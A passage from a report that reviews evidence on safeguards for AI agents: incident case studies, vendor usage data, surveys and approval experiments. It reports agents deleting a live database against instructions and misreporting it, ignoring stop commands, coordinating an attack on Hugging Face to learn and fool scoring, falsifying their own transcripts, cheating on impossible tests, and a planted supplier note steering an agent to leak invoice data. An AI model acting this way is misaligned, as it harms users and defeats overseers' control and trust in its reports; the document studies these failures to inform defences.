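Here a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope, b is the chance that its surroundings let the action take effect, and e is the chance that both happen. Training can lower a, while isolation and least privilege lower b. Halving either one halves e.

An agent that fails will often try again, so the total risk also depends on what makes it stop. Suppose its task is impossible, and write g for the chance on each attempt that it gives up safely and d for the chance that a monitor halts it. If these chances stay constant and nothing limits the number of attempts, the probability that the agent eventually does something out of scope is

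e / (e + g + d)

With e at 1%, g at 4% and no monitor, the result is 20%. A monitor with a 5% chance of halting the agent on each attempt lowers it to 10%. If the agent never gives up and nobody stops it, the result is 100%, however small e is. Limiting retries also helps. Ten attempts at 1% each carry a total risk of about 10%, even if the agent never gives up.

In 19 of the 22 incidents, the agent could reach the open internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. Firms with considerable expertise had environments that were less isolated than they believed, so a firm that ticks "isolated" on a checklist should test that claim. The incidents don't measure the benefit of isolation, because incident reports rarely include agents that tried to get out and failed.

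The agent carried on in 13 incidents, and the reports on five others don't show whether it stopped. Google's Gemini stopped in each of three intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error made the command fail, and the model tried to give up seven more times. The missing safeguard was a working way to quit, though someone who looked only at the outcome might have blamed the model for persisting.

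Letting an agent refer a task to a person may be one of the easier safeguards to add. Bouke cites a benchmark of impossible coding tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases. With the option to refer the task, it cheated in 9%. The benchmark measured cheating on tests, so the effect on more dangerous actions could be different.

The audit is weakest in judging whether a task was possible. A second reader agreed with the first on this for only 55% of the incidents, and most disagreements arose because one of them inferred an answer that the report did not state. The two readers agreed on stopping for 77%.

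### Three incidents

#### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Written rules were therefore in place but did not work. The requirement for human approval also failed, because it was only an instruction and no software enforced it. Development work used the same live database, and the agent had credentials for it. Isolation and least privilege were both missing, and either could have prevented the loss without any improvement in the model.

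An emergency stop would have made no difference, because the customer learned of the deletion only after it was complete. Defences against prompt injection were irrelevant. Wang and colleagues note that the agent misreported what it had done, so the incident also counts against relying on the agent for the record of events.

#### OpenClaw and the inbox

Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent, which lost her instruction to confirm before deleting emails, is the clearest case of an approval requirement that existed only as text. In 28 of the file-damage reports, the agent also lost an instruction, in these cases because the session had grown too long for its context window, and a better model could not have followed the missing instruction either.

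Yue had also followed the advice to widen autonomy gradually, by trying the agent on a test inbox for weeks. The trial didn't reveal the fault because the real inbox was much larger. A trial is informative only if it resembles the real job in the ways that could cause failure, which here included the amount of mail.

The agent had an emergency stop, but Wang, Zhu and colleagues classify the event as a failed intervention because repeated stop commands did not halt it. A stop that depends on the agent reading and obeying a message is only another written instruction. Least privilege would have been more dependable, since the agent's job was to suggest deletions and it didn't need permission to carry them out.

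#### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

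METR concluded that the agents mainly aimed to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Bouke calculates from this that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI names "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as a cause. None of the eleven recommendations common to the main checklists directly calls for such an exit.

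Isolation was in place but did not work. Individual actions did not require approval, and requiring it would hardly have been practical with tens of thousands of agents. The agents' own sense of their limits did not stop them either, since some reasoned that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

Monitoring worked better than the response to it. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, but Axios reports that the staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. An internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board a month earlier. OpenAI says the importance of this activity was not clear to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July. The company began stopping the runs on 19 July, after another alert. The emergency stop was therefore available, but the people who could have used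 it did not know enough to do so. A checklist that includes an emergency stop should also cover who decides to use it and which signs require them to.

There was no outside attacker for prompt injection defences to detect, but the defences may still have been somewhat relevant because some agents adopted goals that other agents had posted. Firms that run several agents together could face a milder version of this problem.

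The case has limited relevance to an office's mail agent because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards and the agents' assigned task was to break into software. METR's account is also limited because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and mainly examined one week of the events. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted in its report.

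### What logs and tests miss

All three incidents show the value of a record that the agent can't alter. During the Hugging Face attack, agents researched ways to falsify the transcripts of their own work. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. These findings support the six cyber agencies' advice to stop agents from writing to their logs, and give investigators a reason to compare a transcript with records from the systems the agent used.

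Better logs would help outsiders only if firms published more of what the logs contain. In the Agent Incident Registry, 390 of the 487 records have no information on how safeguards performed, though safeguards may have been in place. No record describes the agent's access to tools, so the registry can't show whether agents with narrow permissions did less harm. The 97 records that do describe how a safeguard performed are too select a group to make up for the missing information. Future catalogues would be far more useful if each incident report included a short statement of which safeguards were active and what each one did.

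Tests also have gaps. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a standard set of 1,054 test cases for prompt injection. The registry has 12 attack surfaces, which are the kinds of system involved in an incident. By their mapping, InjecAgent covers three of them: coding agents, browser agents and business assistants. It doesn't cover, for example, an agent's stored memory or multi-agent systems. None of its cases covers a failure without an attacker, although the registry has 92 such records. InjecAgent's designers set out to test injection, so a firm would be wrong to consider its agent fully tested because it passed.

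Few tests examine whether agents stop safely, either. Of the 102 evaluations of agent safety that Bouke reviewed, only 26 treated a safe stop as a full, separate outcome, and 20 recorded both safe stops and harmful or rule-breaking actions. Most of the others don't show whether an agent sensibly gave up or failed. A firm can run a basic test of this itself by giving the agent an invoice it has no means of paying and seeing whether it reports the problem or looks for a way around it.

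## What usage data, interviews and surveys show

Unlike incident records, vendors' usage data include sessions in which nothing went wrong. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic and cover Claude Code, its coding agent. Interviews and surveys add what logs can't show, such as whether people read a request before approving it. Almost all of this evidence is about how people supervise agents, with very little about harm.

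### How supervision changes with experience

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked all users to approve each action, but they could turn on automatic approval for a whole session. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts to when it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

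Anthropic thinks this is because beginners check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic reports the two trends separately, so the extra interruptions could come from experienced users who still approve actions one by one. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The interruption rate is therefore evidence that people are involved, but it doesn't measure how often they prevent harm.

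The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. These users may have trusted the agent more from the start. If so, part of the rise in automatic approval reflects who keeps using the product rather than individuals coming to trust it more.

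#### What this means for fixed levels

A firm can't describe Claude Code accurately with one autonomy level, because with the same model and tools, a user may approve every action in one session and let the agent act without approval in the next. A user who turns off approval but interrupts to redirect the work doesn't fit Feng and colleagues' top level, where the user is an observer who can only read the log or shut the agent down.

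Setting a level of agent autonomy for each kind of work may not help much. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Most of the rest is unexplained, and may include noise and individual developers treating activities differently. A firm that sets a level for testing but leaves the settings to its staff will probably get many different levels.

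Wu and colleagues had planned to use Feng and colleagues' five roles in their questionnaire. People who tried an early version found the roles hard and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. The pilot was small, but it suggests the agreement test may go poorly, since assessors are unlikely to agree on levels they struggle to understand.

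Checklists that assign levels also call for more safeguards on more autonomous agents. Wu and colleagues tested 110 pairs of activities and safeguards and found no significant link between autonomy and safeguards in any of them. However, developers who granted more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review. People evidently don't add safeguards on their own as they loosen their supervision, so a firm that wants those safeguards has to arrange for them.

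Anthropic also compared autonomy with risk directly, using almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A Claude model scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Agents that moved containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while agents that checked whether computer systems were running properly averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. A ranking by autonomy alone would put the chemical handlers well below the system checkers. The risk scores are a model's estimates of possible damage, and some of the actions may have been simulated, so this comparison can't replace the prediction test, but it does show that autonomy and potential harm can differ widely.

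#### What this means for widening autonomy gradually

Checklists advise firms to give an agent more autonomy as it proves reliable, but many users already give agents more autonomy without any decision by their firm. Anthropic describes this change as users steadily coming to trust the agent, but adds that some of it may just be people changing a default setting they dislike. Its study doesn't compare accidents among new and experienced users, so it can't show whether the agent was reliable enough to justify that trust.

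Anthropic's own staff come closer to what the advice intends. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But an agent can do damage while completing its task, as the assistant that booked the gym class did.

People can also supervise an agent less because they have grown used to it, without any evidence that it is reliable. In a survey described below, a third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee was concerned at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. A firm should base each increase in an agent's autonomy on the agent's record of errors, because staff will grow more comfortable with the agent whether or not it is reliable.

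Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Its data support the narrower point that many experienced users stop approving individual actions when they have the choice, but don't show that stopping is safe.

### What a 97% approval rate means

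Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks off.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. They may well do so, but like IMDA's override rate, the approval rate also depends on how many requests deserve refusal. Three very different reviewers who each receive 1,000 requests could all approve 97% of them:

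| Reviewer | Harmful requests received | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Misses most of the harm | 100 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Misses all of the harm | 5 | 0 | 30 | 97% |

A rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because users may have become less attentive or the agent may be making fewer bad requests.

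Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' responses to the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, 39% of which they reject. A plan gives users more to disagree with because it covers what to build and how, whereas a permission request may concern a single command that follows from a plan they have already accepted. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users could therefore reject plans more often than commands even if they read both with equal care.

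#### Who reads the requests

People's own accounts are more direct evidence of inattention. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was highest for access to the internet and outside services (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Wu and colleagues point out that this can be reasonable for a familiar, harmless action. It is harder to defend for a file of passwords.

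Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote were not reliably more careful when approving its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is a reason to doubt that awareness training alone will fix approval fatigue, although it doesn't prove that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

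Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied permission decisions in more depth. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the results to design a survey that 115 people completed. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

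Most people adjusted their attention to the risk. Of the 107 practitioners, 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. More than half would never give an agent administrator access, and 59% would never give it access to email or other personal information. Most would thus refuse the office manager's mail agent the access it needs. They were thinking mainly of coding agents, which seldom need a mailbox, so they might decide differently in an office. But their limits, like least privilege, restrict what an agent can access and don't depend on an overall autonomy level.

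Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals. Their interviewees often approved requests because they were tired, had seen similar ones before or had a deadline. If an office manager hurriedly approves 200 payments on the last day of the month, the software could treat those approvals as the manager's policy and stop asking.

A refusal can be unclear too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It eventually stopped asking and tried another approach, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects as well. It stayed within its permissions, but they were broader than the user's request.

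Salerno and colleagues' results also show how much the method of asking can matter. Almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding, or none, of how their agents behave, while 73% of survey respondents claimed full understanding. The groups and questions differed, but claiming understanding on a form is easier than explaining it to a researcher. Some of the survey answers are also hard to reconcile. About 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully, so at least 24 of the 107 respondents claimed the first but not the second.

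Neither study checked people's decisions, so neither shows how many harmful requests they missed. Anthropic measured that in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

### Harm under manual and automated review

Anthropic's August post also compares harm in real use. The comparison concerns auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

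A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review contained harm at least this severe that the user had not explicitly requested. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, but the company does not report how many sessions it compared.

#### How selection could produce the gap

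These are percentages of flagged sessions, but a firm needs to know the percentage of all sessions. Suppose there are 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 automated ones, and 63 in each group involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the harm rate among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 automated sessions, again including all 63, the rate is 2.4%. The two modes would be equally safe, and the rates would differ only because more harmless automated sessions were flagged. This could happen if automated sessions run longer and so contain more actions that might trigger a flag, or if attempts that auto mode blocks also trigger flags.

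Users' choice of mode is another possible cause. Auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had introduced it as a preview for Team plan customers, with others to follow. Anthropic intended it mainly for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and advised against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice did their most dangerous work under manual approval, so those sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed them well.

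Auto mode could also have attracted people who were careless about permissions. In that case, their sessions may have been riskier to begin with, and the true benefit of automated review would be larger than the gap. Longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do harm, which would count against auto mode.

In a session under "manual approval", a person may not have seen the harmful action. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created rules that let certain commands run without a request for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Such rules apply under manual approval, but auto mode suspends the broadest ones. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore have come from commands the user never had a chance to refuse. If so, the remedy would be to remove the rules, which a firm could do without adopting automated review.

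Finally, a model graded the sessions, and auto mode also uses a model to choose what to block. If both tend to miss the same kinds of harmful actions, the grader will often miss those that auto mode let through, and automated review would look safer than it is.

Anthropic could now run a better comparison. On 14 August it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. It could measure harm in random samples of all sessions from both groups, before and after that date. This would largely remove the effects of flagging and of users' choice of mode. Until then, the existing comparison is a reason to doubt that manual approval is always safer, but only weak evidence that automated review reduces harm.

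### How developers choose safeguards

The people who build agents decide which safeguards users get. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on the risks of agents for customers or staff. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their product and explained the order, then drew a diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, with its causes, its consequences and the safeguards against each.

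The developers judged risks largely by their effect on the product. Fourteen prioritized risks that made the agent worse at its task, 13 prioritized risks that could deter users, and 11 prioritized risks that could lead to regulatory violations. Wider effects such as job losses were not a central concern. The developers also tended to prioritize risks that were hard to reduce, because nobody yet fully understood how to deal with them.

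Teams that gave a risk priority did not necessarily build the safeguard. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering effort, and 15 said that some risks were another team's responsibility or outside their own role. One agent depended on another team's tool that had a security flaw, and that team did not prioritize fixing it. The interviews support the checklists' advice to name an owner, at least to the extent that missing ownership is an obstacle, but they don't show whether naming one solves the problem.

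Many safeguards also made the product less useful. Fifteen developers restricted the agent to predetermined steps or answers, eight limited its tools and seven had users confirm or revise its actions. One developer said of such limits, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". A developer who follows a checklist's recommendation of least privilege may have to remove the feature that customers are paying for. This gives firms a reason to choose the weakest version of a safeguard that still satisfies the checklist.

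The developers often couldn't tell whether their safeguards worked. Ten had trouble assessing risks, for example because nobody could say for certain what a correct answer would be. Seventeen worried that their safeguards were inconsistent. Many of these safeguards were language models that checked the agent's work, so they could also fail unpredictably. One developer relied on a disclaimer but called it "a crappy solution".

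Lee and colleagues studied a single company and chose people who had already dealt with agents' risks, so developers elsewhere may be less aware of those risks. The numbers are counts of people who raised a point in an interview of about an hour, not adoption rates. Seven developers described human approval, but others may have used it without mentioning it.

### What the industry surveys measure

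Surveys of firms cover far more people, but in much less detail. Three are quoted especially often. The Cloud Security Alliance ran two of them and announced them within a week of each other in April 2026, in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The third is Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026).

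| Survey | Respondents | Paid for by | Much-quoted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, autumn 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Zenity | 53% had agents exceed their intended permissions |
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security | 82% found previously unknown agents |
| Deloitte, August to September 2025 | 3,235 senior leaders | Deloitte | 21% have a mature model for governing agents |

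Zenity and Token Security each paid for a survey and helped write its questions. Token Security sells software that discovers agents, and its survey found that firms have undiscovered agents. Zenity sells software that detects agents' misbehaviour, and only 16% of respondents in its survey were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. The answers may still be accurate, but a sponsor that helps choose the questions can steer attention towards problems that its products address.

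#### Wording and headlines

In the Token Security survey, 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents during the past year. The survey's headline is that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but an agent is no longer unknown once a firm has found it. Finding one may be a sign that the firm's inventory is improving, and the firms that found none could be the ones with the most hidden agents.

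The Zenity survey's main result is that 53% of organisations had agents exceed their permissions, but in the same announcement Zenity's chief executive calls such violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". The higher figure seems to count everyone except the 8% who said their agents never exceed their permissions. The announcement does not include the answers of the remaining 39% or so.

The two surveys also found different incident rates. In the first, 47% of respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and in the second, 65% reported an incident related to agents. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap with samples of this size. Incidents may have increased in the few months between the surveys, but the second description is also broader. It could include an agent crashing a system, which is not necessarily a security incident.

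Deloitte's 21% figure depends on what each leader understood by "mature". The report doesn't define the term or print the wording of this question, though it does for many others. It also found that only 23% of companies were using agents at least moderately, so much of the apparent shortfall in governance may come from companies with few or no agents to govern. The surveyed companies aren't typical either. The web page for Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* describes them as organisations "on the leading edge of AI". The same page advertises Deloitte's help with adopting agents.

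#### Adoption and confidence

The surveys are more useful for learning which safeguards firms say they have. In the January survey, 53% of respondents let agents do low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier actions, 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% ran agents with full autonomy. When an agent exceeded its scope, 38% required human approval and only 11% blocked the action automatically. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' study, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, but only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, although logging is among the checklists' most common recommendations.

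Other results measure confidence, which can be badly wrong. In the January survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, but 82% had recently found agents they had not known about. Pessimism is equally hard to interpret. In a third survey, commissioned by the company Strata Identity, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 84% of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access, but nobody audited them to check whether they were right.

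None of these announcements compares incidents at firms with and without a given safeguard. The Cloud Security Alliance could make that comparison from the answers to its January survey, but the result could easily mislead. Firms that run more agents are likely to have more incidents and more reason to adopt safeguards. A firm that monitors its agents well will also notice incidents that others miss, so good monitoring could appear to cause incidents. A useful survey would at least ask how many agents each firm runs and how it learned of each incident.

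Deloitte makes one claim about effect, which is that the most successful companies start with lower-risk uses, build up governance and then expand deliberately. This is close to the checklists' advice to widen autonomy gradually, but the report gives no figures for the claim and does not explain how Deloitte measured success. Deloitte could test the claim by surveying the same companies again a year later and comparing those that expanded slowly with those that did not.

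## Experiments on human approval

Human approval is the safeguard that checklists recommend most often, and it is also one of the best tested. Several times in 2026, researchers planted harmful requests and counted how many people approved. The results vary widely. People stopped about one harmful request in seven in the largest experiment, and about three in four in a small one that gave participants much more information.

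### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

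Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
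| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Human approval had some effect, since every command would have run without it, but the effect was small given the dozens of interruptions involved.

#### Combining people with software

Judging from the table, a person may add little to automated approval, although the six cyber agencies recommend adding one when the stakes are high. Requiring commands to pass both the tester and the reviewer would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone.

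Testers and the software reviewer tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses instead of 6. Some commands may have looked more harmless than others to both.

But the tester and the reviewer judged the commands separately, so the table can't show how people behave when they work with such software. If the software referred only doubtful requests to a person, that person would see far fewer requests and might read each one properly. But people might also check less carefully because they knew the software was checking too. A firm that wants to use both people and software would need to test them together.

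A good reviewer also approves harmless requests, but Anthropic does not report how many of these the testers and the software refused. Software that blocked everything would have scored 100% in the experiment. The actual software is clearly less strict in practice, since Anthropic reports that it blocked something in only about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto. That figure does not show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

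#### Approval fatigue

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more requests refused it about 5% of the time, while the reviewer's refusal rate stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence that approval fatigue affects people who supervise agents.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to show the command. If it did not, people who click through requests quickly may be overrepresented among those who had already seen 50 when the command appeared, and some of the decline would reflect their habits instead of tiredness.

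Fatigue within the session also can't be the main problem, because people missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of approving from their ordinary work, and a rest between sessions would probably not break it. Wu and colleagues found that most developers thought agents reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

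#### How far to trust the result

Real users might be more careful than the testers, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful than they are at work.

Anthropic's commercial interest in fewer interruptions is a reason for caution here too. The company says that staff at its business customers who use automated review complete about 25% more code changes. It also advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. This advice is compatible with the experiment, since checking one important change is different from reviewing the fiftieth request of the day, as a tester might. But the experiment provides no evidence that such a check works.

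### Overreach in everyday tasks

Many of the people who approve agents' actions will not be programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry and preregistered the main analyses. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, including buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

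One group approved or refused each action. A second group used automated review, which allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all those that overreached, to the participant. A third group first wrote standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

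| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their rules decided very little in advance, because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

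#### Why did rule-writers approve more?

Some of the difference in approvals comes from selection. Wary participants who wrote "never" for private information got no requests about it, so the remaining requests went to more permissive people. But selection can't explain the gap in the table's last row, which also counts actions blocked by "never" rules.

Haste doesn't obviously explain this either, since the rule-writers spent about nine seconds on each request and people who approved everything spent about eight. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan's data can't confirm this. People in all three groups felt similarly in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

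Yan later recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, so the groups were not formed entirely at random. This does not seem to have caused the result, because the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 participants originally assigned at random.

Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision. All the actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without preventing any necessary work. Only 10 of 35 people chose that rule, but they could not have known in advance that none of these actions would be necessary, and "never" rules for other kinds of action did block 11 necessary ones. A firm has better information because it can check what its agent has needed in the past. If the office manager's mail agent has never needed to delete a contract, "never" is a better rule than "ask".

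#### Overreach is not always harm

Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks did not require it, even if the participant was happy with it. One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% of the participants asked to approve each action accepted. Without that call, the share of overreach they let through falls from 40% to 32%. Some people may also have wanted the $12 travel insurance. The 40.3% figure therefore overstates how often people failed to pay attention.

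Other approvals are harder to explain as good choices. About a third of the people asked to approve every action let the assistant permanently delete the timesheet, and as many let it read their bank transactions. In the rules group, people approved 24 of 56 actions that matched an example they had marked "never" before the simulated day began. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have been less strict when approving actions than when setting rules.

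### Why people did better in one study than the other

People who reviewed every action stopped about 60% of the overreach in Yan's study, whereas Anthropic's testers stopped 14% of the dangerous commands. The studies differ in so many ways at once that their results can't show which difference mattered. There are several plausible candidates:

- **Frequency.** Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session of mostly routine requests. The older experiments on luggage images also found that people miss far more targets when targets are rare.
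- **Language.** Yan's participants read descriptions such as "Read your private messages". Anthropic's testers had to work out from a command what it would do.
- **Length.** Yan's whole study took about 11 minutes, and nobody saw more than 18 requests. But Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session, so length probably explains only a small part of the gap.
- **Instructions.** Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant". Just before the task, they had also answered questions about an assistant that buys things or reads messages without being asked. Anthropic's testers had come to write code.

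A mail agent combines features of both studies. Its requests can be in plain language, but harmful ones will be rare, and the office manager has other work to do. An experiment that varied only how many requests were harmful would show which result a firm using such an agent should expect.

### Showing what an action will do

Giving people better information has the strongest experimental support of the ways to improve approval. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested it in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, using a problem that ordinary approval requests hide. In their scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into "report.csv", and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a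 person can see the problem only by connecting the file's origin with the user's restriction.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, presented in one of four designs. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but connected them in a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows.

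| What the request showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on several intermediate steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with either of the last two designs. Firms therefore have good reason to show the original instructions and the relevant history, but less reason to expect a summary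 sentence to help much.

More informative requests take longer to read. At 200 requests a day, the first design would take the office manager about 54 minutes and the fourth about an hour and 51 minutes. People also refused more harmless requests with the more informative designs, which matters more when nearly all requests are harmless. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may become less attentive when malicious requests are rare, so the approval rates in their table could be much too optimistic for an office.

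#### Where the information comes from

The facts in these requests came from a separate recorder, not from the agent's account of its own work. This matters because an agent's account can be wrong. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 technology workers use a web-browsing agent. In one task, a participant ordered a pizza with side dishes. According to the agent's log, it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

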